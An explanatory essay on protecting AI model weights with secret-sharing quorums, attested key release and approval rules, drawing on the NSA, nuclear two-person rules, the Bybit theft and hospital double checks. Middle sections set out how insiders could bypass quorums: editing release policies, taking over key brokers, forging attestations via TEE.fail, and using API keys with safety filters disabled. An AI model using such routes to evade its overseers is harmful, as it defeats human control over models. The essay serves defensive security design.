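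The best-known attempt to impose a two-person rule on administrators came after Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA). Keith Alexander, the agency's director, promised a two-person rule for administrators with access like Snowden's. Officials compared the rule to the way nuclear weapons are handled.

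Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general examined how far the NSA had carried out its reforms. The agency had introduced two-person access to data centres and machine rooms, but it had no guidance on managing the keys and did not consistently lock the server racks inside. It had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully put in place the technology to monitor them. This is a discouraging precedent for AI companies, because the NSA had strong reasons to act and far more experience of secrecy than any of them. A two-person rule at the door also does not stop an administrator who connects over the network.

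### Which of these conditions hold for weights

A company can copy some of the features that make the nuclear rule work. It can keep key shares away from the machines that store the weights, much as the Air Force moved the unlock code out of the control centres. It can choose people from different departments and train them to recognise a suspicious request. It also has more time than a missile crew for most decisions.

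Share holders in a cryptographic quorum have a harder judgement to make than launch officers, who check whether two codes match. When an engineer asks to copy weights to a new cluster, a share holder has to decide whether the work is legitimate, whether it really needs the weights, and whether the cluster is secure. They can't tell any of this from a valid signature on the request.

The State Department lawyer's distinction between custody and control also applies differently to model weights. A company keeps control of a stolen file if it is encrypted, but that protection ends once the weights are decrypted, whereas a warhead's lock stays with it wherever it goes. Weights are also much more like the NSA's documents than like a missile in that someone can copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing is missing when the company checks.

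Nuclear missiles and model weights differ most in how often people need to use them. No Minuteman crew has ever launched a missile in war, so the rule has succeeded by keeping the missiles in their silos. An AI company makes money by running its models, and it constantly loads their weights onto new machines. It can't gather a security officer and two executives every time a server restarts. It will have to let the quorum approve a group of machines or a program in advance, and after that anyone who controls those machines may be able to copy the weights without further approval from the quorum.

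## How does a written approval rule become a set of authorised groups?

The company has to decide exactly which groups of people can approve a request, whether the request is for one decryption or a whole cluster of machines. A written policy can leave this vague, but once a key is split, any group of share holders either can rebuild it or cannot. Translating the policy into shares therefore raises questions that the people who wrote it may never have considered, such as whether someone with two jobs can approve a request twice.

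Suppose a company has three security officers, five executives and four safety staff. Under the base rule, one security officer and two executives can open the weights. The safety-team rule also requires one of the safety staff.

### Counting the groups

The base rule has 30 minimal authorised groups, because there are three ways to choose the officer and ten ways to choose the pair of executives. If the company instead used a plain threshold and accepted any three of the eight officers and executives, it would have 56 minimal groups. These would include the 30 the company wants, but also 15 with two officers and one executive, one with all three officers, and 10 with only executives. The last 10 are the most worrying, because three executives could open the weights without anyone from security.

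Under the safety-team rule, any of the four safety staff can complete each of the 30 groups, which makes 120 minimal groups of four people. This stricter rule has more minimal groups than the base rule, so the number of minimal groups is a poor measure of how much a rule restricts access. Counting all authorised groups, minimal or not, is better. Twelve people can form 4,096 groups, including the empty one. The base rule authorises 2,912 of these and the safety-team rule 2,730. The difference is the 182 groups that satisfy the base rule but have no safety member.

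### Who can refuse

A rule's blocking groups form what cryptographers call the "dual" of its access structure. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* (2012) defines the dual as all sets of people whose complement (everyone outside the set) is not an authorised group.

Swapping "and" with "or" and replacing "k of n" with "n − k + 1 of n" turns the approval rule into its dual, which describes the blocking groups. The base rule is "one of three officers and two of five executives", so its dual is "three of three officers or four of five executives". If all three officers refuse, no one else can give the officer approval, and if four executives refuse, only one is left, but the rule needs two.

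| Rule | Minimal authorised groups | Minimal blocking groups |
|---|---|---|
| Any three of the eight officers and executives | 56 groups of three | 28 groups of six |
| Base rule | 30 groups of three | All three officers, or any four executives (6 groups) |
| Safety-team rule | 120 groups of four | The same six, or all four safety staff (7 groups) |

The plain threshold gives the security officers no veto, because the executives can reach it without them. The base rule gives the officers a veto, but it also makes it easier for the executives to block approval, since only four of them need to refuse.

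A lost share has the same effect as a refusal. Under either of its rules, the company can lose any two shares and still open the weights. If all three officers lose their shares, the weights stay locked permanently unless another copy of the key exists. In a company with only one security officer, losing that officer's share would have the same result.

The company can also enforce a rule with ordinary padlocks by fitting one lock for each minimal blocking group and giving a key to everyone in that group. The base rule needs six locks. The three officers each have a key to one lock, and a different set of four executives has keys to each of the other five. Each executive can open four of those five locks, and any other executive can open the fifth.

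This works well for a small company but quickly becomes impractical as the number of people grows. Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. A threshold scheme replaces the locks and keys with one share per scientist.

### Roles and ranks

Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, treated threshold schemes as a natural generalisation of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but thought that real organisations needed more than a head count. In one example, a treaty requires two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American team to agree before an action can go ahead, so no number of Russians can authorise it without two Americans. Simmons called such schemes compartmented, and the base rule is one of them.

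Other rules depend on rank. A bank might let either two vice presidents or three senior tellers open its vault. It could set up a separate threshold scheme for each rank, but then one vice president and two senior tellers could not open the vault together. Simmons thought that would probably be unacceptable, since a vice president should be able to do anything a teller can.

Shamir proposed giving important people more shares. If a company requires three shares to sign a cheque, the president might hold three, each vice president two and every other executive one. The president can then sign alone, and a vice president needs one colleague. The same idea works for the bank if each vice president has three shares, each senior teller has two, and the vault needs six. One vice president and two tellers can open it because they have seven shares, but one vice president and one teller have only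 five. Simmons objected that the most senior people would have to protect the most secret material, and described schemes in which everyone's share is the same size.

Extra shares have a more basic problem for model weights. They make people substitutes for one another, and a company that draws its approvers from several departments is trying to prevent exactly that. In fact, no allocation of extra shares can reproduce the base rule:

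- One officer and two executives can open the weights, but five executives can't. An officer must therefore count for more than three executives.
- Three officers and one executive can't open the weights either. An executive must therefore count for more than two officers.

The two cannot both be true. Giving different officers different numbers of shares doesn't remove the contradiction, because it still applies to the average number of shares held by an officer and by an executive. The company needs a separate part of the key for each compartment.

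### Building the key from one part per compartment

For the safety-team rule, the dealer writes the key as the sum of three numbers, one each for the security, executive and safety compartments. The dealer then shares each number within its own compartment. This is Benaloh and Leichter's method, with an "and" between the compartments and a threshold inside each one.

Take the toy key 7 again, modulo 11, and let the three numbers be 6, 9 and 3. They add up to 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The shares could be as follows:

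- Every security officer gets 6.
- The executives get points on the line 9 + 7x. At x = 1 to 5 its values are 5, 1, 8, 4 and 0.
- Each of the safety staff gets 3.

Suppose a security officer, executives 1 and 2 and one of the safety staff agree to open the weights. Executive 1 holds the value 5 and executive 2 holds 1, so the slope is −4, or 7 modulo 11. The value at x = 0 is therefore 5 − 7 = −2, or 9 modulo 11. Adding the security and safety numbers to 9 gives the key.

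If every officer and executive took part but no safety staff did, they would know only that the first two numbers add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11. Without the safety number, they could learn nothing about the key from that sum.

Everyone here holds a single share as long as the key. A more literal approach, splitting the key separately for each of the 120 minimal groups, would give each officer 40 shares, each executive 48 and each member of the safety staff 30. Some rules have no such convenient structure. According to Applebaum, Beimel and colleagues in *Secret-Sharing Schemes for General and Uniform Access Structures*, for over 30 years the best known general method needed shares that nearly doubled in size with each added holder. A company avoids this growth if its rule is a short list of departments, each with its own threshold.

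The three security officers all hold the same number, 6. When only one of three holders is needed, Shamir's method uses a polynomial of degree zero, whose graph is a flat line, so every share has the same value. The number therefore doesn't show which officer entered it. If the company later discovers that someone misused the weights, it can't use the shares to implicate or rule out any of the three.

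The executives' shares differ from one another, but they are not good evidence of who took part either, because any two executives who pool their shares can use the line to work out everybody else's. Executives 1 and 2 could work out that executive 5 holds 0, then enter that share instead of one of their own. A company that wants reliable evidence needs a separate record, such as a personal digital signature on each approval.

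Identical copies also make it harder to handle departures. Shamir pointed out that a share is deleted only when the person leaving makes it inaccessible "even to himself", and a former security officer may remember the number 6 or have copied it. The company has to give the remaining officers a new number, but if it changes only that number, the sum will no longer equal the key.

Benaloh and Leichter described a property that solves this. If each person adds their share of one secret to their share of another, the results are shares of the two secrets' sum. The dealer can therefore split the number 0 under the same rule, say into 2, 4 and 5, and have everyone add the new share to the old one. The security number becomes 8 and the others change as well, but the key is still 7. The former officer's 6 no longer works with anyone's new shares. Nobody has to reassemble the key, but a single resignation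 creates a lot of work because all the remaining holders have to take part and destroy their old shares.

### When one person has two roles

The base rule requires three signatures, but two people can supply them if one of them holds shares in two compartments. Suppose the chief security officer is one of the three security officers and also one of the five executives, and holds a share in each compartment. Any of the other four executives could then complete the quorum with the chief security officer, so four pairs could authorise access. A rule that required one security officer, one executive and one member of the safety staff would have the same flaw, because the chief security officer and any member of the safety staff could fill all three roles.

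The arithmetic can't detect this, because the shares are correct and come from the right compartments, so the company has to deal with it when assigning the shares. It could make the chief security officer choose a compartment, which leaves 18 minimal groups if the choice is security and 20 if it is the executives. Or it could let the chief security officer act in either role, but only once per request. That allows 26 groups of three people, and Benaloh and Leichter's method can produce the shares, but the formula is longer and in its simplest form gives the chief security officer and each of the other executives two shares. Making the chief security officer choose is easier to get right and easier for an auditor to check.

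Dual roles can also arise by accident. If an executive lends a share to another executive before going on holiday, the borrower can act as two executives. If a member of the safety staff becomes an executive, the company can issue them an executive's share but can't make them forget the safety number. It has to replace that number for the whole safety team, as it would if the person had left.

A written rule should therefore specify how many different people must take part as well as which roles they must fill. The company also needs to check this again whenever it reorganises, since the changes can weaken the quorum even if the shares stay the same.

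### How much a safety share is worth

The safety-team rule gives the safety staff a veto only if all four refuse, because any one member's approval satisfies the rule.

Suppose each of the four members would wrongly approve a dangerous request with probability 0.1, independently of the others. A requester who asked one member at random and accepted the answer would get approval 10% of the time. But a requester who is refused can ask the next member, so the chance of getting at least one approval is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Hiring more safety staff makes this worse. With ten people in the compartment and the same rule, the chance rises to about 65%.

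If the company requires two approvals from the four, the chance of getting them falls to about 5%. The disadvantage is that harmless requests are more likely to get stuck. Suppose each person would also wrongly refuse a harmless request with a probability of 0.1:

| Safety approvals required, out of four | Chance that a dangerous request gets them | Chance that a harmless request does not |
|---|---|---|
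| One | 34% | 0.01% |
| Two | 5% | 0.4% |
| Three | 0.4% | 5% |
| Four | 0.01% | 34% |

Most companies would do better to require two approvals than one, even though a single approval hardly ever delays harmless work. The second approval makes a dangerous request over six times less likely to succeed, and the two-approval rule still delays only about one harmless request in 270. For a rare and irreversible step, such as sending a copy of the weights to another organisation, three approvals may be worth the extra delay. These figures assume that approvers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for colleagues who rely on the same briefing.

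If the company required two safety approvals, any three of the safety staff could together block approval, and there would be 180 minimal authorised groups of five people each. A single objector would still have no veto. The company would have to require all four safety approvals to give each member of the team a veto, and the last row of the table shows the drawbacks of that rule.

### Why shares cannot express an objection

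A company might prefer a lighter rule, under which an officer and two executives can open the weights unless one of the safety staff objects. No set of shares can express this rule directly. *Infinite Secret Sharing* (2013) explains that if a group can recover the secret, it can still do so when more members are added, a property cryptographers call monotonicity. The officer and two executives together have enough information to calculate the key, even if a member of the safety staff objects.

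The company can require an approval instead of allowing an objection, as the safety-team rule does. If the safety staff are all on holiday, the "unless" rule lets every request through, but the safety-team rule blocks them all. A company that adopts the stricter version therefore has to make sure someone is available to answer.

Slides from the Online Sofia Seminar describe the United Nations Security Council's veto as a required approval. In their version, a resolution needs the support of nine of the 15 members, including all five permanent ones. Giving the permanent members extra shares is enough to implement this rule. Each permanent member gets seven shares, each other member gets one, and the threshold is 39. The permanent members hold 35 shares together and need four more supporters, but if one of them is missing, the other 14 members have only 38. In practice, a permanent member can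 abstain without blocking a resolution, and only a vote against blocks it. Shares can't capture this difference, because a holder who abstains and one who objects both contribute nothing.

A machine could come closer to implementing the "unless" rule by holding the safety number and releasing it after 48 hours if none of the safety staff had objected. But the machine would then hold a share in the safety compartment, and whoever administered it could release the number despite an objection. The company would have replaced that part of its cryptographic quorum with approval software.

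Some cryptographers have tried to build objections into secret sharing itself. *Some Interesting Constructions for Secret Sharing Schemes* (Donovan, 1994) covers only monotone rules but refers readers to Beutelspacher for non-monotone ones. Beutelspacher used projective geometry to design threshold schemes in which a large enough minority could prevent everyone else from rebuilding the key. Later researchers achieved the same effect by combining Shamir's scheme with techniques from error-correcting codes, which recover messages that arrive with mistakes.

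With the toy shares, an objection of this sort could work if a device takes shares from executives 1, 2 and 3 and checks that all three points lie on one line before it rebuilds the executive number. Executives 1 and 2 approve, so they enter their true shares, 5 and 1. Executive 3 objects by entering 10 instead of 8. No line passes through all three points, so the device stops.

A more sophisticated device could ignore a few false shares, so that only a larger minority could stop it. Simmons described a scheme by McEliece and Sarwate in which k + 2s holders can recover a secret that normally takes k, as long as no more than s of their shares are false. With a threshold of two, four executives could recover the secret despite one false share, but two objectors submitting false shares could spoil the result.

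In either case, executives 1 and 2 can start again without the objectors. They can combine their two shares on another computer or on paper and get 9 as before. Likewise, in any scheme, a group that can rebuild the key when an objector is absent can also rebuild it when the objector is present, by leaving out whatever the objector contributes.

A veto of this kind therefore requires a device that the approvers can't bypass. The company could seal the shares inside tamper-resistant cards that respond only to that device, and program the device to count objections. This may be a sensible design, but the veto then depends on the security of the cards and the device. If the company wants its safety team to be able to stop access even when executives control the machines, requiring the team's share is much safer.

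### Writing the companies' rules as formulas

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published approval rules are very short when written as formulas. The table below treats each required approval as a share.

| Decision | Formula | Who is involved but has no share |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights at Anthropic | The employee who asks and one eligible colleague | Security staff who monitor access |
| Ordinary risk decision at Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Experts who draft or criticise the report; the Board and the Trust, which learn of the decision afterwards |
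| Decision at Anthropic that relies heavily on marginal risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer and Board and Trust | Outside reviewers |
| Change to Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer and Board | The Trust, which the others must consult |
| Deployment at OpenAI | Chief executive or a designate | Safety Advisory Group; the Board and its Safety and Security Committee |

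OpenAI's rule for access to weights is missing because the company has not published enough detail to write it as a formula.

Donovan says that everyone in a properly designed scheme should be able to turn at least one unauthorised group into an authorised one by joining it, which helps to separate approval from advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails this test. The advisers' agreement is unnecessary if the chief executive has approved a deployment, and it is not enough if neither the chief executive nor a designate has approved it. Their advice may well change the chief executive's mind, but a key can't enforce that influence.

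The OpenAI Board can reverse a decision, so the rule has the form "unless the Board objects", which cannot be encoded in shares. To give the Board a share, OpenAI would have to require leadership to get the Board's approval in advance.

The Board and the Trust are groups with their own voting rules, but two of Anthropic's formulas treat each as a single person. *On the Composition of Secret Sharing Schemes Related to Codes* describes how to put one access structure inside another, so the dealer could share the Board's number among its directors. If a board of seven decided by majority, any four directors could supply or withhold its number.

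Anthropic's two rules for risk decisions are harder to combine. In the single formula "the chief executive and the officer, or those two with the Board and the Trust", the second half has no effect, because any group that satisfies it already satisfies the first. The Board and the Trust matter only if someone first decides that marginal risk plays a major role, and distributing the shares differently cannot replace that judgement.

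Simmons described a type of scheme in which the holders receive their shares in advance, but the shares are useless, even all together, until an extra number arrives. Minuteman crews have needed a similar unlock code since 1977. If the Board and the Trust held the extra number for each new model, the chief executive and the officer would have to ask them every time. The exceptional rule would then apply to every model, which would be a stricter policy than the one Anthropic has adopted.

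The formula for changing the policy also affects the other formulas. It does not include the Trust, so the chief executive, the officer and the Board could remove the Trust from decisions about marginal risk and then proceed without it. The Trust has some protection because it can appoint some of the directors, and a split key would give it more. If the Trust held one of the numbers in the sum, the other three could not rebuild the key without the Trust, even after amending the policy, unless they had another copy of the key or access to the decrypted weights.

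## What does a key quorum control once the weights are in use?

A key quorum controls whether the encrypted weights can be decrypted. Once they are decrypted on a machine, whoever runs that machine controls that copy, unless the company has a way to block their access. An AI company has decrypted copies on many machines at once, because computers need them to train a model, test it or answer customers' questions.

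### From training to backup

The weights are readable before there is any file to encrypt. During training, the computers calculate the weights and hold them in working memory, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. The engineers who run the cluster can access them there, and the staff of a cloud company that owns the machines may be able to as well.

A training run also saves its progress regularly in files called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. The cluster can encrypt each checkpoint with a public key, which can't decrypt it, while the company splits the private key that can among its share holders. The cluster can then save checkpoints without approval, but needs the quorum to read them. After a crash, it has to read the latest checkpoint to resume training. The company won't want to gather a quorum every time this happens, so it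 will probably let the cluster keep its own key to recent checkpoints, which the quorum doesn't control.

| Stage | Are the weights readable? | Who administers the place |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, in memory | Engineers who run the cluster, and any cloud company that owns it |
| Storage | No, if the company encrypted the file | Storage administrators, who can copy or delete the file |
| Loading | Yes, once the key arrives | Whoever controls the program that receives the key |
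| Inference (answering requests) | Yes, in memory | Administrators of the machines, and any cloud company that owns them |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | Yes, and so is the new version | Research engineers, or the team that runs a fine-tuning service |
| Backup | Only if the original was | Backup administrators |

A key quorum protects the weights best in storage, where an administrator can take the file but can't read it, and much less during inference. On ordinary machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in the host's memory and on the connections between chips. The operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several users) and someone with physical access can all read them there.

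Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, who satisfy the base rule, approve one decryption of a model's weights on Monday to load them onto a new cluster. On Tuesday an engineer who administers the cluster copies the decrypted weights from its memory. The engineer needs no key shares to do this, and the copy will still work if all three holders destroy their shares on Wednesday.

Once the weights are in use, their size again helps the defenders. Transferring a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. For this reason, Anthropic limits the rate at which data can leave its sensitive environments. It also blocks staff and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. These controls are valuable, but they have the same weakness as approval software because administrators can change them.

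Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, which the old encryption doesn't cover. In February 2026, Anthropic's inventory of its models included Claude Gov, a version with extra training for national security work that refuses fewer requests. It runs in Amazon's clouds for secret and top secret work, and Anthropic did not monitor how people used it. There may be good reasons for these choices, but they show how much a later version can differ from the original in its behavior and deployment. If the company wants the same people to approve access to a fine-tuned version, it has to encrypt that version under the same rule before anyone stores or ships it.

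A backup of the encrypted weights file is as safe as the original, but a backup of a working disk or a snapshot of a machine's memory may contain readable weights. If the key leaks, the company can re-encrypt its current file with a new key, but the old key will still open every old backup until someone deletes or re-encrypts that backup. In their white paper on protecting models during inference, Anthropic and the security company Irregular give insecure backups as an example of what they leave out.

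### Sending the key only to an approved program

A company can narrow the gap by approving a program instead of a person or a machine. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, closed to the operating system and the machine's administrators. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory and disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program. It can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. The program still works with unencrypted weights inside the protected area, as Irregular notes, but the people who run the machine can't read them.

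Attested key release uses this statement to decide where the key may go. It might work like this:

1. The company builds the program that will run the model and calculates a measurement of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The quorum approves that measurement. The company records it in a release policy, the list of conditions under which the key may leave safekeeping.
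3. An operator starts the program on a suitable machine, and the hardware measures what has actually loaded.
4. The program asks a key broker, the service that hands out keys, for a random number that nobody has used before. This stops an attacker from replaying an old attestation.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the random number, the measurement and a fresh public key that belongs to this run of the program.
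6. The broker checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement is on the approved list. It then encrypts the model key with the program's public key, so that only this run of the program can open it.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

The quorum doesn't have to meet again when a server restarts, because its approval covers every machine that can prove it is running the approved program. An engineer with access to the cluster can still switch it off but can't read its memory. Speed is no longer much of an objection, because in the Blackwell benchmark, changes to software and configuration made protected inference almost as fast as ordinary inference.

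Companies already sell versions of this. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service in which the AI developer runs its models on protected hardware and relies on Intel to check attestations. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar design for models that run on someone else's machines. The model provider ships an encrypted model and a locked-down program, and a key-release service supplies the key only after attestation succeeds.

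OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing for AI, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a standard for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Its key check closely follows steps 4 to 6, and the developer can withdraw access later if conditions change. OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA chip and on AMD and Intel servers. However, the standard is still a developer preview, and its public demonstration is a simulation with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but not the hardware.

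Share holders can shut down a running model by withdrawing their approval only if the program has to request the key again regularly, such as every day, and erase the weights when the broker refuses. Otherwise, a program that already has the weights can keep running. Withdrawing approval also can't stop a copy outside the protected area, because that copy can run without requesting the key.

### Who can change the program?

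The attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a visitor read its memory, or a command that writes the weights to a disk, it will still pass the hardware's check. An insider who wants the weights can therefore try to change what the company approves instead of trying to get the key.

The easiest way around the quorum is through a software update. Each new version has a new measurement, and the broker won't give it the key until someone adds that measurement to the release policy. Developers often update the software that runs their models, so there will be pressure to let engineers edit the policy themselves. An engineer who can do this can approve a program that sends the weights elsewhere, and the broker will give it the key without approval from Ana, Ben or Chloe.

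Companies can avoid constantly editing the policy by having it accept any program that carries the company's digital signature. The signing key then becomes as powerful as the key to the weights, because whoever holds it can get any program accepted. The company can split the signing key as well, and some schemes let a quorum sign jointly without ever reassembling the key. The company also has to remove old versions from the policy, or an insider could load one and exploit a flaw that the company has since fixed.

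The quorum needs authority over program updates, the release policy and the signing keys, as well as the key to the weights. Below, a software-update quorum means a group that must approve all such changes.

The broker is another weak point. If it holds the whole key, anyone who takes it over can release the key to any program, and splitting the key then gives no more protection than approval software would. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers its design does not cover.

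A company could let the quorum control updates by giving each share holder a separate broker that holds only that person's share and list of approved programs. Under the base rule, a program would start once the brokers of one security officer and two executives had accepted its attestation and sent it their shares, which it would use to rebuild the key inside the protected area. A new version would run only after enough holders had added it to their lists. Under the safety-team rule, the executives couldn't load a program that the whole safety team had rejected. This works only if different people administer the brokers, because a single infrastructure team that ran them all could collect the shares.

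Share holders also have to know what a program does before they approve it, and they can't learn that from its fingerprint. NVIDIA suggests that high-assurance deployments may need a source code review, an outside audit, or evidence that the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the reviewed code gets the same program. Doing this for every update is a lot of work. A company could reduce it by keeping the part of the program that handles the weights small and rarely changing that part.

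Anthropic's existing code reviews could do part of this work. In an April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models, Anthropic wrote that these reviews covered most of the significant code used directly for model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. Research programs also read weights, so a quorum that approved only the programs that serve customers would not control research programs' access.

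NVIDIA's trust model has a more basic limitation for a company worried about its own staff, because it treats the model provider as a single party. It carefully separates the provider from the customer and from the operator of the machines, who is responsible for keeping the service available but should never see readable weights. But it does not protect against a malicious program from the provider. That is reasonable for NVIDIA, which sells chips to companies that distrust one another. OPAQUE likewise presents its standard as protecting the model from the customer. A quorum is meant to stop an insider at the developer from slipping a bad program past colleagues, so the company has to add the internal checks itself.

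### When the hardware's proof is false

All of this depends on the attestation being genuine. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed the TEE.fail attack. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker with physical access places a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracts secret keys from the traffic. The attack works against protections from Intel and AMD. Some of the extracted keys sign attestations, and an attacker can use those keys to defeat NVIDIA's protections too. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, though the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's core.

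Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign a statement that an approved program is running in protected hardware when it is running on an ordinary computer. The broker finds nothing wrong and sends the model key to a machine the attacker can read. This can happen even when the share holders approved the right program and no one broke the encryption or the secret sharing. Pogorelec describes this as a sharp limit of the Weight Custody Manifest, since a valid signature looks the same whether the chip or a thief produced it.

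Chipmakers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) responded that the research did not change its position that these physical attacks are out of scope, and NVIDIA also excludes them from its trust model. A company can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to chips that it has registered and keeps in guarded buildings. If the broker instead accepts any genuine chip, an attacker could buy one and take it apart.

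Trusted hardware doesn't fully protect the weights against these attacks, but it does make them harder to copy. An administrator who could once have copied the weights remotely would now have to enter a data centre and tamper with a machine. The greatest remaining risk is from people who already work next to the machines.

### Using a model without having its weights

Many people who want to misuse a model can get the answers they need through the same interface as everyone else, without having the weights. A customer's program identifies itself with an API key, a password for sending requests to the model. This key is unrelated to the one that decrypts the weights.

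An incident in the spring of 2026 shows the difference. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had access to its models for their work. A few exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), this route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April, contained it within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day.

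Nobody took any weights, and a quorum on the weight key would not have stopped the contractors. The model was already running on Anthropic's machines, where an approved program answered requests that came with a working API key, as it was meant to. Tighter control of accounts and API keys might have stopped them.

The contractors' access could still have reduced the value of Anthropic's weights. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) considered it unlikely that anyone had used the access for biological weapons and worried more about distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. There is no public evidence that the contractors did this, but The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that Anthropic had identified distillation campaigns by seven laboratories based in China, all aimed at generally available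 models rather than Mythos. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability without anyone decrypting the weights, though it doesn't reproduce them and the resulting model may be worse.

Safeguards can also fail while the weights stay locked. From May 2025 to April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. The flag also turned off the logging that would have drawn attention to suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff who read a selection found no clearly concerning misuse.

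Even a software-update quorum might have missed this, because turning off a program's filters with a setting it already contains doesn't change the program's measurement. When they approved the program, the share holders would have had to ask who could use the setting and for which traffic.

### Which quorum governs which action

A company that wants a quorum to control the filters should therefore build the filter settings into the approved program. It could do the same with the list of people who may use the model, which would give the quorum some control over release. Otherwise, if a model is already running for tests, an administrator could open it to customers by changing account permissions. The table assumes that the company uses attested key release and that the hardware works as intended.

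| Action | What governs it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the encrypted file | Neither | The copy is useless without the key |
| Copy readable weights from a running machine | Software-update quorum | On ordinary hardware, neither |
| Run the model on another machine | Key quorum | One approval covers every machine that proves it runs the approved program |
| Use a model that is already running | Neither | An account or API key is enough |
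| Fine-tune the stored weights | Both | The key quorum controls reading the file, and the software-update quorum controls the training program |
| Fine-tune through a customer service | Software-update quorum | It approves the service, not each customer's job |
| Remove safeguards by switching off filters | Software-update quorum | Only if the approved program fixes the settings |
| Remove safeguards by training away refusals | Both | Neither, if someone already has a readable copy |
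| Get round safeguards with a jailbreak | Neither | Filters and monitoring may catch it |
| Release the model to customers | Neither | The software-update quorum, if the approved program fixes who may use the model |
| Release the weights to the public | Key quorum | Neither, if someone already has a readable copy |

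## Does a valid approval show that anyone checked the request?

Whether a quorum controls the key or the software, it stops a bad request only if the share holders notice that something is wrong. Suppose Ana's share has just helped to rebuild a key. Three different things might be true:

- Someone used Ana's share.
- Ana meant to approve this particular request.
- Ana had enough information to judge the request, and judged it.

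Secret sharing shows only that someone used the share. The arithmetic is the same whether Ana studied the request for an hour, approved it without reading it, or lost her share to a thief. Her share is the same number for every request. If she enters it to load a model onto one cluster, a machine that an attacker has altered could reuse it to load the model somewhere else.

A digital signature is better evidence of intent, because it is valid only for one exact message. But it proves what the signer's device signed, which may differ from what the signer read on a screen.

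### The Bybit theft

Bybit is a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2025 it lost more than $1.4 billion from a "cold wallet", a store of cryptocurrency that a company keeps offline for safety. At least three authorised people had to sign any transaction from this wallet, and they managed it through the web page of a service called Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what happened:

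1. The attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the code of the web page. The page behaved normally for everyone except Bybit.
2. A Bybit signer opened a routine transfer and clicked to sign it. The altered code swapped in a different transaction and sent that one to the signer's own wallet for approval.
3. Once the signer had approved, the code put the original details back next to the new signature, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer.
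4. After collecting three signatures, the attackers submitted the swapped transaction themselves. The program controlling the cold wallet checked the signatures and found them valid.
5. The transaction replaced that program with one the attackers had written, and they emptied the wallet.

The altered code disappeared from Safe's servers two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder's *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (2025).

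The signers might have caught the swap on their own wallet devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without verifying the full details there. Rivas and colleagues found, however, that even a device able to display the transaction would have shown mostly long strings of characters. Few people would have noticed the most important difference, a single digit that was a 1 where ordinary transfers had a 0. Bybit had also properly signed a transaction with a 1 the month before.

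Requiring five signatures instead of three would probably not have helped, because all the signers relied on the same page. An AI company's weights could be stolen in much the same way if everyone holding a key share read requests on the same internal website. Ana, Ben and Chloe would see a request to restart a customer-facing service, while their devices approved a program that copies the weights elsewhere.

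### Do second checkers catch mistakes?

Even when the screen is accurate, people may not read it closely. Much of the evidence on this comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In an independent check, each nurse works through the prescription and dose separately. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, such as the drug and dose.

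In *Is Independent Double-Checking Superior to Single-Checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, sometimes checking alone and sometimes checking independently of each other, in random order. The researchers planted errors in the medicines, giving the nurses 640 chances to catch one.

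| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The double check helped experienced nurses a great deal but did not help less experienced ones. The less experienced nurses appeared to do worse with it, though that could be chance. They seem to have relied on their partners, since their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they went first in a pair. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because someone else shares it.

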